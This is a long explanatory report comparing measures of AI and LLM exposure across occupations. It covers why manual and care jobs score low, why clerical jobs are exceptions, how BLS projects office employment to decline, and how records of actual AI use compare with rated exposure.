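Of the 22 job families, construction scores lowest on the final measure and computer work scores highest. Nearly all of the difference comes from the share of tasks an LLM could address. If answers for construction tasks had the lower acceptance rate of computer work, construction's score would fall only from 12 percent to about 10. If an LLM could address as large a share of construction tasks as computer tasks, the score would rise to about 64 percent, above that of computer work.

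LLMs are therefore quite good at the written part of a builder's job, such as estimates and safety notices, but that part is small. The high acceptance rate calls for some caution because different people judged each job family, and a builder may be less demanding about a written estimate than a programmer is about code.

The more important weakness is in the first column, which explains almost everything but comes from GPT-4's ratings of which tasks an LLM could help with. Only the second column comes from a test. The screening also kept tasks that are only partly text, and a written example had to represent just "a meaningful portion" of the original task. Someone who gets an acceptable plan for repairing a wall, for example, still has to repair it. The 12 percent for construction is therefore probably too high, and the true gap may be wider.

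Better answers alone would not close the gap between the shares of construction and computer tasks that LLMs can complete. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of the tasks by 2030, which they treat as a fast scenario. Even if evaluators accepted every answer, LLMs would complete about 18 percent of construction tasks and 94 percent of computer tasks, and the gap would grow from 40 percentage points to about 76.

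### Why AI mastered schooled work first

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. The skills that were hard to give computers are ones people learn with almost no schooling, such as seeing a step or picking up a cup, whereas people spend years at school learning to do algebra and write reports.

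Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it. People find abstract thought hard because it is recent and natural selection has had little time to improve it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that the human genome is far too small to store finished skills. It holds roughly 400 megabytes by Erdil's estimate, while describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. The genome can therefore specify only how the brain is built and how it learns, and each person acquires the skills during life. For old abilities that mattered for survival, evolution had a long time to improve the brain's design for learning them. AI developers must compensate with more data and computing power, which is easier for recent skills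 such as writing and programming.

Erdil calls this picture speculative. Almost everyone learns to walk and handle objects well, so these skills look easier than mathematics or chess, in which people differ much more. If the picture is right, a large gap between the typical person and the best is a sign that evolution has done little to refine a skill and that AI may master it early.

The argument also helps explain the education pattern, although Erdil does not discuss job requirements. An employer hiring someone to clear tables can assume that most applicants can see and carry plates, and the rest of the job takes only days or weeks to learn, so there is no reason to ask for a certificate. A budget office asks for a degree because it can't assume that applicants know how to analyze accounts. Jobs that rely on skills nearly everyone gains without school would therefore have both low schooling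 requirements and low exposure. This explanation fits dishwashers better than electricians, whose skills most people lack and take years to learn, though mostly outside college.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it seems true only because of the tasks people choose to discuss. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both. Researchers rarely mention such tasks because they are either trivial or hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people appears to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

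Tests of AI agents that operate a computer provide some evidence for this criticism. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3 percent of the tasks that people rated as hard were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4 percent of the medium tasks and 44.4 percent of the easy ones. Among tasks done on a computer, those that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too. Many of the easy tasks still gave the agents trouble because the agents had to interpret the screen and interact with it.

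Moravec's paradox helps explain why office jobs are more exposed than manual jobs, but it doesn't imply that the office jobs requiring the most schooling are the most exposed. This is consistent with the measurements, in which exposure rises steeply from manual to office jobs and then levels off around the bachelor's degree.

The essay's author also warns that a hard problem can suddenly become easier. Recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until a deep learning breakthrough around 2012. But recent tests show that vision is still a weak point, even for models that need no body.

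In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the front of a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

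The researchers designed the exam to target known weaknesses. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 73 percent also depends on how many questions involve pictures. The exam is therefore better evidence of where the remaining errors are than of how often AI misreads a scene at work. The best models' high scores show that they can now answer most simple visual questions.

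People still outperform AI models on harder visual judgments. The AI company Elorian and the data company Scale AI built *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 questions about what a picture or video implies without showing it directly. People answered 93.1 percent correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly. On questions about physical space, such as what fits or what is within reach, the scores were 94.9 and 53.6 percent.

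Some of the questions in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) resemble decisions that manual workers make all the time. One shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains are bearing its weight. The chains are taut, but three leading models answered that they were slack on all three attempts. A rigger who made that mistake with a crane could kill someone. The models are improving quickly, however, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 30.5 percent and its successor, Opus 5.5, scoring 44.6 percent.

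These results also suggest a flaw in the AIOE. It counts image recognition as an area of AI progress, so it rates jobs that rely on eyesight as more exposed. If models can name the chain but can't tell whether it is under load, the AIOE may overstate the exposure of manual jobs that depend on visual judgment.

### Text, practice and feedback

School mostly teaches codified knowledge, which people can write down and test in an exam. Much of what a manual worker knows is tacit. An experienced roofer can feel underfoot that a board is rotten but would struggle to describe the feeling well enough for a beginner to recognize it.

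The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can put into words. In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this idea to automation and called it Polanyi's paradox, as Schaal (2025) recounts in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. Programmers have to state every rule in a conventional program, so a task whose rules nobody can state is hard to automate, which is also why earlier software mostly took over routine work.

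LLMs have weakened this barrier. Nobody can list all the rules for turning down a job applicant tactfully, but a model can learn the pattern from the many rejection letters that exist. Having enough recorded examples of a skill now matters more than being able to explain it.

Office workers produce reports, contracts and computer code as part of their jobs, and LLMs learn from data in that form. Roofers produce roofs, and a video of the job shows how a roofer moves but leaves out how hard the hammer hits, how the shingle feels and what the roofer does when a foot starts to slip. Nobody has recorded these details on anything like the scale of written text.

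Schaal tried to measure such differences directly. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- how much people's performance varies
- how much tacit knowledge the task needs
- how much training data exists
- whether the human brain has a built-in advantage

Management, science and technical jobs ranked highest on the combined index, while maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs ranked lowest. Riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters were among the lowest-ranked occupations.

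The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the beta score, even though Schaal's instructions never asked whether an LLM could save time. This is encouraging for the theory, but the support isn't fully independent because AI models supplied the ratings and had probably read the usual arguments about which jobs AI will affect. The index also doesn't show whether tacit knowledge is more common in jobs that require little schooling. Schaal describes the index's relationship with wages as positive in some places and negative in others. Managers and surgeons also rely on experience they can't fully explain, so tacit knowledge alone doesn't separate manual jobs from professional ones.

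Digital work is also easier to check. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won each one, while there is no comparable way to grade millions of legal arguments. Code and mathematics are closer to chess, because a computer can run code and test the result, or check a proof line by line. Kelly and colleagues list formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids flow, among AI's recent achievements. Physical work is harder to check, since a practice roof uses up materials and a leak may not show until the next storm.

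The worker ratings in Mertens and colleagues' study give this idea only mixed support. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate of all the job families, as the idea predicts, but computer work was also below average, even though a machine can check much of it. The computer tasks took people about 20 hours on average, compared with 10 for legal tasks, and this difference may have hidden an advantage for computer work. Law is also among the most exposed fields on the AIOE, although it has no automatic checker. The supply of text therefore seems to explain more about which jobs AI reaches, while ease of checking may have more to do with how fast AI becomes excellent at them.

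### Education when the tasks are alike

If task content explains the pattern, education should predict little about exposure among jobs with similar tasks. This is true of the beta score almost by definition, because researchers calculate it from task ratings. Two jobs with the same tasks would get practically the same score even if one required a doctorate. Education would therefore explain nothing more in a regression that included every task. If the regression used only a few rough measures of the work, any remaining effect of education could reflect tasks that those measures missed.

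Yu gives an indirect answer to how few features of the work are needed to explain the pattern. The study uses AI exposure, among other factors, to explain bad working conditions. Within broad groups of occupations, jobs with a beta score for AI exposure one standard deviation higher are, on average, 0.343 standard deviations less dull, dirty and dangerous.

Yu then added a measure of physical demands, which averages O\*NET's ratings for climbing, kneeling or crouching, bending or twisting, and standing. The coefficient shrank from −0.343 to −0.093. Adding wages and job zones left it almost unchanged at −0.095, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.214 to 0.023.

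Four ratings of a job's physical demands account for nearly three-quarters of the link between LLM exposure and working conditions, and schooling and pay add almost nothing. We would expect this if the physical content of the work explains the pattern, but it does not measure the effect of education on exposure. The result is also less clear for the AIOE, which still has a coefficient of −0.186 after all the adjustments, with an interval entirely below zero.

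Yu's figures also suggest that repetitive work isn't what makes these jobs less exposed to LLMs. Repetition and machine-paced work were only weakly linked to the beta score (−0.102, with an interval that includes zero). Having little say over one's tasks was more strongly linked to it (−0.334), although Yu did not test whether the two links differ. Office workers also do repetitive work, such as paperwork, that an LLM can handle easily.

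The British survey described earlier comes closer to a direct test, since exposure is the outcome and detailed occupation stands in for task content. The exposure gap between graduates and other workers nearly disappeared within the same occupation, as expected if differences in tasks explain the gap.

### In-person care

Physical work can explain why the least exposed jobs seldom require a degree, but care work needs to be considered separately because much of it is hands-on, yet its schooling requirements vary widely. A home health aide may start with a high school diploma and brief training, while a surgeon trains for more than a decade.

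On the AIOE, care jobs are much closer to average exposure than construction jobs are. Sartor and colleagues' average scores are −0.36 for healthcare support, −0.34 for personal care and service, and +0.12 for healthcare practitioners. Community and social service jobs, which include counselors, average +0.89, and education and library jobs average +1.02. Jobs that involve advising clients score higher than jobs that involve bathing patients because the AIOE treats speaking and understanding language as abilities that AI affects.

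Steele (2024), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Employment?*, considers high AI exposure scores for teachers and mental health counselors implausible because their work depends on understanding other people. Steele's own measure estimates how much of a job AI could automate within a generation. It is based on whether each of 41 work activities needs any of three things that are hard to automate: understanding what others think and feel, flexible dexterity, and setting goals or strategy.

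In one version, each of the three adds a third to an activity's safety score. In another, every activity starts at 0.2, dexterity adds 0.4 and the other two add 0.2 each. An activity that needs only dexterity scores 0.33 in the first version and 0.60 in the second. One that needs only an understanding of people scores 0.33 and 0.40. An activity that needs both, such as calming a frightened patient while changing a dressing, scores 0.67 and 0.80. On this view, hands-on care is protected by its need for both dexterity and an understanding of people, while roofing is protected mostly by its need for dexterity.

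Erdil instead distinguishes working in person from working with one's hands. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but their jobs don't demand complex perception or movement, so Erdil expects AI to automate them sooner than the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Steele and Erdil agree that plumbing is hard to automate but disagree about teaching, because they differ on whether understanding people is a separate barrier or just more language for an AI to learn.

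The worker ratings are not enough to answer this question. Evaluators accepted 61 percent of AI answers to tasks in education and 61.5 percent in community and social service, close to the average for all jobs. But each example had to fit into a single written exchange, so the study left out tasks that depend on repeated contact with a person. An acceptable lesson plan is weak evidence that an AI could keep a class of ten-year-olds working.

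Care jobs also require schooling because a beginner's mistakes can harm patients. A new roofer can learn on the job because an experienced roofer can show them how to replace a badly laid shingle, but hospitals and licensing boards require surgeons to complete years of study and supervised practice before they operate on their own. Much of what surgeons study is codified knowledge that an LLM also has, but a surgeon still has to perform the operation by hand.

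## Which jobs break the pattern?

Two groups of occupations don't fit the link between schooling and AI exposure. Customer service representatives, data entry keyers and other clerical workers usually need only a high school diploma, but their jobs are among the most exposed. Surgeons, dentists and nurses train for years but do much of their work by hand, and their exposure is average or low.

The clerical group is by far the larger exception. Figures in BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) imply that office and administrative support occupations have nearly 19 million jobs, about 11 percent of the US total.

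### Exposed jobs that need no degree

Microsoft researchers measured the exposure of both groups with records of AI use. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. An LLM matched each conversation to some of the 332 "intermediate work activities" in O\*NET, such as analyzing market conditions. The researchers then gave every occupation an AI applicability score:

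AI applicability = Σ (weight × completion × scope)

The weight is the activity's share of the occupation's work. Completion is how often the AI finished the user's task, and scope is how often it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The sum leaves out any activity that makes up less than 0.05 percent of Copilot use.

In the table, "coverage" is the share of an occupation's work that passes this threshold. The other columns are averages over many activities, so multiplying them only approximates the score.

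| Occupation | Usual entry education | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | High school diploma | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Telephone operators | High school diploma | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Telemarketers | None | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| New accounts clerks at banks | High school diploma | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
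| Nursing assistants | Certificate | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Dental degree and residency | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Prosthodontists | Dental degree and residency | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Surgical assistants | Certificate | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Completion is almost the same for customer service representatives (0.90) and oral surgeons (0.89). Most of the gap between their scores comes from coverage, because people constantly use Copilot for the kinds of work customer service representatives do and hardly ever for the kinds oral surgeons do.

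Clerical jobs score high partly because the chatbot often does the clerk's work for the customer. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated each score twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the AI did, and averaged the two. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is teaching the user to operate it. Providing information to customers was 8.6 times as common among the AI's actions as among the users' goals. Someone who gets an answer from Copilot may not call the help line, so a customer service representative's workload can shrink even if they never use AI.

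Of the 40 occupations with the highest exposure scores, 16 normally require a high school diploma or less. These 16 account for about 5.5 million of the 8.5 million jobs in the top 40, including 2.9 million in customer service. Most workers in the top 40 are therefore in jobs that don't require a degree, even though the list can look as if it is mostly writers, historians and mathematicians.

Some of the 16 jobs probably rank too high. Passenger attendants are third, and restaurant hosts are also on the list, because both spend much of their time giving people information. The score counts this as the same activity whether it happens in a chat window or in the aisle of a train. According to BLS, the final version of the Microsoft measure also accounts for whether a task is physical, which should lower the scores of these jobs.

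Data entry keyers, typists and general office clerks are missing from Microsoft's top 40. The Copilot records contain only chats, and companies are more likely to automate data entry with software that sends documents to an AI model in bulk than to have someone paste them into a chatbot. Anthropic's observed exposure score also counts requests sent by software. Data entry keyers score 67 percent on it because their main task is to read documents and enter the data. Customer service representatives rank second, behind computer programmers at 75 percent.

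Clerical work also has high theoretical exposure. By the beta measure, LLMs could speed up tasks making up 90 percent of office and administrative work, almost as much as in computer and mathematical work. Office clerks don't need a bachelor's degree, as programmers usually do, but both work with text and numbers on a screen.

### Professional work done by hand

Only two of the 40 occupations with the lowest Microsoft scores require a bachelor's degree or more. They are oral surgeons, who remove teeth and repair jaws, and prosthodontists, who fit crowns and dentures. Together they hold fewer than 5,000 of the 5.6 million jobs in these 40 occupations. Several others, including nursing assistants, massage therapists and surgical assistants, usually require a certificate beyond high school but no degree.

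Most hands-on professionals have middling scores because their jobs combine physical tasks with reading, writing and decisions. Surgeons score almost exactly average on the AIOE, which is based on abilities and so includes the reasoning and reading they need in the operating room as well as at a desk. They score very low on the Microsoft measure, which is based on activities, because a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as removing a wisdom tooth.

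Registered nurses usually need a bachelor's degree. They write up charts and explain treatments, which an LLM could help with, but they also insert IV lines and change dressings, which it can't do. Their job family is close to average on the AIOE. Nursing assistants mostly bathe, feed and move patients, and their Microsoft score is only 0.03. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the tasks suggest that nurses are more exposed than the assistants they work with. If so, exposure still rises with schooling among nursing staff on a hospital ward, even though nurses are an exception in the labor market as a whole.

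BLS expects employment to grow 8.0 percent among healthcare practitioners and technical workers from 2025 to 2035, and 41 percent among nurse practitioners, the most of any occupation. It attributes the growth in healthcare to an aging population and more chronic disease, and does not cite low AI exposure as a reason.

### Equal exposure, different prospects

Customer service representatives and web developers are both in BLS's very high exposure category. But BLS projects that customer service employment will fall 5 percent by 2035, while web developer employment will grow nearly 4 percent, TechInformed reports. Two studies from the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, examine whether highly exposed jobs that require a degree generally fare better than those that don't.

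In the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), Erik Vasilauskas and Michael Horrigan measured how important and how intensive the 16 work activities that the Pew analysts had rated as highly exposed are in each occupation. They then matched the results to the BLS employment projections for 2023 to 2033. Among the highly exposed occupations, accountants, engineers and information security analysts were expected to grow, while payroll clerks, data entry workers and customer service representatives were expected to shrink. Some jobs that require some college or an associate's degree were expected to grow and others to shrink.

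The second study is much more detailed. In *AI Exposure and the Future of Work*, Vasilauskas and Horrigan (2026) rank 2,087 detailed work activities by exposure, sort occupations into four groups from least to most exposed, and use the projections for 2024 to 2034. Physical work, caregiving, sensory judgment and dealing with people in person mostly rank low in exposure.

BLS projects growth in all four groups. Within the most exposed quarter, however, the projections differ sharply by required education, according to the Upjohn Institute:

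| Education usually required for entry | Projected change in employment, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

Highly exposed jobs that require a bachelor's degree account for nearly 40 percent of all projected U.S. job growth. The dividing line is the bachelor's degree, since jobs that require some college are expected to do slightly worse than jobs that require only a high school diploma. Bookkeeping clerks are probably one reason, because they usually need some college but no degree, and BLS expects this large occupation to shrink.

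Horrigan thinks AI mostly complements professional workers. He also said at an October 2025 conference, summarized in GWIKS's *Charting a Sustainable Fiscal Future* (2026), that exposed jobs with low education requirements will probably shrink as employers use more technology per worker.

The projections don't fully support this reading. BLS publishes a reason for each adjustment, and for many professional jobs the reason is rising demand, while AI appears only as a limit on growth. BLS expects companies to need more information security analysts because of cyberattacks, "offset slightly" by automation and AI. It expects banks and investment firms to need more financial advisors because the population is aging, partly offset by automated advice services. BLS doesn't base either forecast on evidence that AI makes these workers more valuable.

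BLS also expects software to reduce employment in some occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, including insurance underwriting, credit analysis and computer programming. The 7.2 percent average combines these with occupations that are growing fast.

The projections also depend partly on exposure scores, so comparing the two is not a fully independent test. According to BLS slides for the National Academies, its staff used such scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to investigate for effects of AI, and then adjusted some of the projections. That dependence somewhat weakens the Upjohn results and the small correlation between observed exposure and projected growth that Massenkoff and McCrory present as a check on their measure. But it doesn't explain why the projections differ by education among jobs with similar exposure.

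### Why office jobs are shrinking

The newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, also show a decline in office work. BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, while total employment grows 3.5 percent. It expects no other major occupational group to lose as many jobs or shrink as fast.

The table's employment figures come from BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, and the causes come from the list of reasons BLS published with the previous year's projections.

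| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Cause given by BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% | Computers that process speech and language |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −6.0% | Electronic filing and file sharing |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1,889,800 | −6.0% | Technology such as AI systems |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% | Bookkeeping software |
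| Bank tellers | 339,200 | −13.2% | Online banking, better ATMs, video kiosks |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% | AI, machine learning, mobile data capture, text recognition |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% | Other workers doing their own typing, machine learning |

The steepest declines are in small occupations. Typists would lose more than a third of their jobs, but that is only about 13,900 jobs. General office clerks would lose 156,200 jobs, a drop of 6 percent over ten years, or about 0.6 percent a year. Employers could often manage that by not replacing people who leave, which would spare many current clerks but leave fewer openings for new ones.

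BLS distinguishes several ways technology can reduce employment in an occupation, including three that did not require LLMs. Bookkeeping software raises productivity, so fewer clerks can keep the same number of accounts. Banking apps let customers make transactions without a teller. Typists lose work mostly to colleagues, because nearly everyone in an office can now type.

The causes BLS lists allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline involves AI. The 30 occupations with the largest projected losses include 14 office occupations, which together would lose about 758,000 jobs. BLS names AI, machine learning or language processing as a general cause for four of the 14: customer service representatives, general secretaries, data entry keyers and typists. These four account for about 303,000 of the lost office jobs, or 40 percent. Most of the other office losses are in occupations for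 which BLS cites older technology.

BLS doesn't divide an occupation's decline among its causes, so the 40 percent is not an estimate of the jobs that AI itself will eliminate. It can overstate AI's effect, because data entry keyers would lose work to mobile data capture even without better AI. It can also understate that effect, because the "automated software" that BLS cites for bookkeepers and payroll clerks increasingly contains AI.

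High exposure and a falling job count don't prove that AI is eliminating jobs. Telephone operators have a Microsoft score of 0.42, and BLS expects nearly 28 percent of their jobs to disappear by 2035. But BLS attributes the decline to automated phone systems, according to TechInformed.

Office employment was already under pressure before chatbots. Emily Rolen, the lead economist in BLS's projections division, told reporters that technology had been limiting demand for office workers in the projections of "the last several cycles" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). According to the same report, the unemployment rate for office and administrative workers was 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but still below the rate for all workers.

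### What the projections assume

BLS presents these numbers as what would happen under certain assumptions, not as a forecast. Several of those assumptions matter for AI.

The projections start from a table of about 800 occupations and 300 industries. For each industry, BLS estimates future employment and each occupation's share of it. Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers, 5,000 of them clerks, and BLS expects it to grow to 110,000. If new software reduces the clerks' share from 5 percent to 4.4 percent, the industry will have 4,840 clerks, a loss of 160. If the share falls only to 4.7 percent, it will have 5,170, a gain of 170. An occupation can therefore keep growing even when BLS expects technology to reduce its share of an industry's jobs.

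BLS takes most of these relationships from past data. It assumes that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace, and it adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says this assumption has generally held up, partly because employers take time to integrate new technology. But BLS warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past.

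The projections also assume that labor supply and demand match at full employment in the final year, so they can show jobs moving from one occupation to another but can't show AI causing mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projection would show more output and the same number of jobs. Unequal gains would change the job numbers, but BLS says it has no data to estimate them with.

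If AI moves faster than BLS assumes, clerical jobs could disappear sooner than projected, but the growth of highly exposed professional jobs is probably the less certain part of the Upjohn result. Software has been reducing clerical work for years, so the projected decline continues an existing trend. The projected professional growth depends on demand continuing to rise faster than productivity, which would be much less certain with AI that can do most of a web developer's or accountant's work than it was with earlier software. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past government projections got the direction of change right but added little predictive value beyond extending earlier trends in a straight line.

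### Who holds the clerical jobs

Most clerical workers are women, while men hold most jobs in construction and other heavy manual work. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that American women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men. In the data Anthropic used, women's share of the most exposed quarter of workers was 16 percentage points higher than their share of workers with no observed exposure. Outside the United States, ISIS Malaysia also found that women and clerical workers were more likely to have highly exposed jobs.

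Averages for all workers with a high school diploma hide this difference. In a hypothetical group of 50 men and 50 women who all stopped at a diploma, 10 of the men and 25 of the women have clerical jobs with an exposure score of 0.40, and everyone else does manual work with a score of 0.02. These scores are typical of the Microsoft results. The group's average is 0.15, which looks like moderately low exposure, although nobody in it has a score near 0.15. The separate averages, 0.21 for the women and about 0.10 for the men, still mix people who are barely exposed with people whose jobs are among the most exposed in the country.

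The Pew figures for 2022 have the same problem. Workers with only a high school diploma looked fairly safe from AI as a group because few of them had one of the most exposed jobs. A woman who answers phones for an insurance company is one of those few, though she has the same diploma as a roofer. If her job disappears, her prospects will depend on her adaptive capacity, meaning her savings, the skills she can use elsewhere and the jobs available nearby, rather than on the average exposure of people with her level of schooling.

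## Do different indices and records of actual AI use show the same pattern?

Most indices of AI exposure and most records of AI use show low numbers for manual jobs that require little schooling and high numbers for professional jobs that require a degree. They differ most on clerical work, which ranks near the top in exposure even though clerical workers report fairly little AI use. An older index, of suitability for machine learning, shows hardly any link with education.

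### LLM scores and the AIOE

Yu reports that the beta score and the AIOE have a correlation of 0.833 and a rank correlation of 0.853 across 780 American occupations. The beta score starts from tasks and the AIOE from abilities, and they assume different kinds of AI, so the education pattern doesn't depend on a single scoring method.

The agreement between the two indices is weak confirmation, because both take their job descriptions from O\*NET. If O\*NET understated how much paperwork home health aides do, its task list and its ability ratings would both make the job look too manual, and both scores would be too low. The International Labour Organization's index is better evidence, because it ranks occupations in a similar order without using American job descriptions.

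Exposure doesn't rise perfectly smoothly with education, even on the LLM scores. Eloundou and colleagues found high exposure in occupations that require some college but no degree, a category with only a handful of occupations, including bookkeeping clerks.

### An older score with a flatter gradient

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published a score called suitability for machine learning, which rates how well machine learning in general could handle an occupation's tasks. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) compares this score with workers' schooling. Occupations where more than 80 percent of workers have a college degree score both above and below average, so a degree is a poor predictor of an occupation's score.

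The main reason is probably that machine learning in 2018 worked best on narrow problems with a clear input, a correct answer and many past examples, such as flagging a suspicious card payment or a defective part. Jobs at every level of schooling include tasks like these. Writing a report and advising a client don't fit that description well, although LLMs can now help with both. According to the 2021 paper, even developing machine learning systems can get a low suitability score, and the people who do that work usually have degrees. Because most occupations score within about half a point of one another on a five-point scale, small differences in the ratings can also change an occupation's rank a lot.

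The score also poorly predicts who uses today's AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that the score explains 0.6 percent of the differences in AI use among occupations, while the AIOE explains 53 percent. The score's flat gradient is therefore little reason to doubt the education pattern for LLMs, though it does suggest that the pattern depends on the kind of AI.

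### Rating tasks in context

Most LLM exposure scores come from a person or a model judging a task from a short description alone. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much the scores change when the raters know more about the work. Seven AI models that anyone can download rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, using an updated version of the Eloundou rubric.

In one condition, the models also received context, including up to five passages from recent news and research about AI and the task, and six facts about the occupation, such as how often its workers talk to people face to face. The models had to split each task into steps and base the rating on the step that takes up most of the time. For example, if a task consists of a long physical examination and a short written note, faster note-taking isn't enough to make the task exposed.

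The authors also calibrated the ratings to records of Claude use. They weighted each model's ratings so that the weighted average came as close as possible to observed use. Only 7.6 percent of the matched tasks had any recorded use, so the model that gave the lowest ratings received about half of the total weight.

The table compares the versions. The correlations are with the observed exposure of 756 occupations.

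| Version | Average task score | Correlation with observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 ratings from 2023 | 0.348 | 0.640 |
| New models, no context, not calibrated | 0.465 | 0.602 |
| New models, no context, calibrated | 0.377 | 0.635 |
| New models, context, not calibrated | 0.311 | 0.662 |
| New models, context, calibrated | 0.257 | 0.686 |

Context and calibration lower the scores a lot but only slightly improve their match with actual AI use. The rank correlations differ even less, from 0.688 to 0.702, so the new versions rank occupations hardly any better.

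The comparison isn't a fair test either, because a task can count toward observed exposure only if the original ratings marked it as feasible for an LLM, which favors those ratings, while calibration favors the versions that use it. The version with context but no calibration avoids the second problem, but its advantage over the original ratings (0.662 against 0.640) is small enough that it could be due to chance. Better evidence for the new models comes from a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical, which doesn't use Claude data. If we pick one task of each kind at random, the non-physical task has the higher score about 82 percent of the time under the original ratings and 87 to 92 percent of the time under the new versions.

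Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version with both context and calibration, general pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Mouchel and colleagues report results by pay rather than by schooling. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, average exposure falls from 0.177 on the original ratings to 0.127 with context and 0.086 with context and calibration. Among the highest-paid fifth, the corresponding averages are 0.498, 0.493 and 0.418. The gap between the two groups stays within 0.32 to 0.37, but the ratio grows from 2.8 to 4.9, mostly because the lowest-paid group's average becomes so small.

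Low-paid jobs mostly require little schooling, so jobs that need a high school diploma or less probably score even lower on the new index. Office and administrative support is also among the groups whose scores fall the most, while scores for legal and business occupations rise. Since clerical jobs are the largest group of highly exposed jobs that don't require a degree, lowering their scores would make exposure rise more steeply with education.

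The authors warn against treating a low score as a sign of safety. Their news and research passages cover office software much better than physical work, so the models had less evidence for rating manual tasks. Calibration has a similar weakness, because it lowers scores in areas where Claude's customers don't work, even if AI could help there.

The number of exposed workers also depends on how much credit a task gets if AI needs extra software to speed it up. If such tasks get no credit, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the original ratings, and 13.9 million do on the new version with context alone. If they get full credit, the numbers are 74.1 million and 48.7 million. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the index is for, so no evidence about AI can settle it.

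### Claude use by required education

Records of AI use can show whether the pattern holds without relying on raters' judgment. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) matched Anthropic's usage data with O\*NET's education requirements for 670 occupations. The rank correlation between the two is 0.425 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.49). Average exposure is 12 to 13 percent in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1 percent in those that require little preparation.

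A correlation of 0.425 is only moderate, even though the averages differ more than tenfold. This is partly because degree occupations vary so much. About 30 percent of them have no recorded Claude use, like many manual jobs. Clerical occupations also weaken the correlation, because they have a lot of recorded use but don't require a degree. Fan also counts every occupation equally, so one with a few thousand workers affects the results as much as one with millions.

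### Whose conversations the records contain

A job can look unexposed in these records simply because few of its workers use Claude. The records come from one company's customers, many of whom work at desks. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4 percent of American jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of the use that comes through business software. Food preparation has 8.8 percent of jobs and 0.7 percent of those conversations.

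Yin and Ogut adjusted observed exposure to match the makeup of the American workforce. Statistical assistants fell 340 places in the exposure ranking, customer service representatives rose 145 and office clerks rose 132. The three most exposed occupations became customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, none of which requires a degree.

The adjustment factors each occupation's share of total employment into its score, so large occupations rise partly because they are large. The new ranking helps find where much of the exposed work is, but it doesn't show that a typical cashier's job is more exposed than a typical programmer's. It is therefore a weaker challenge to the education pattern than it first appears.

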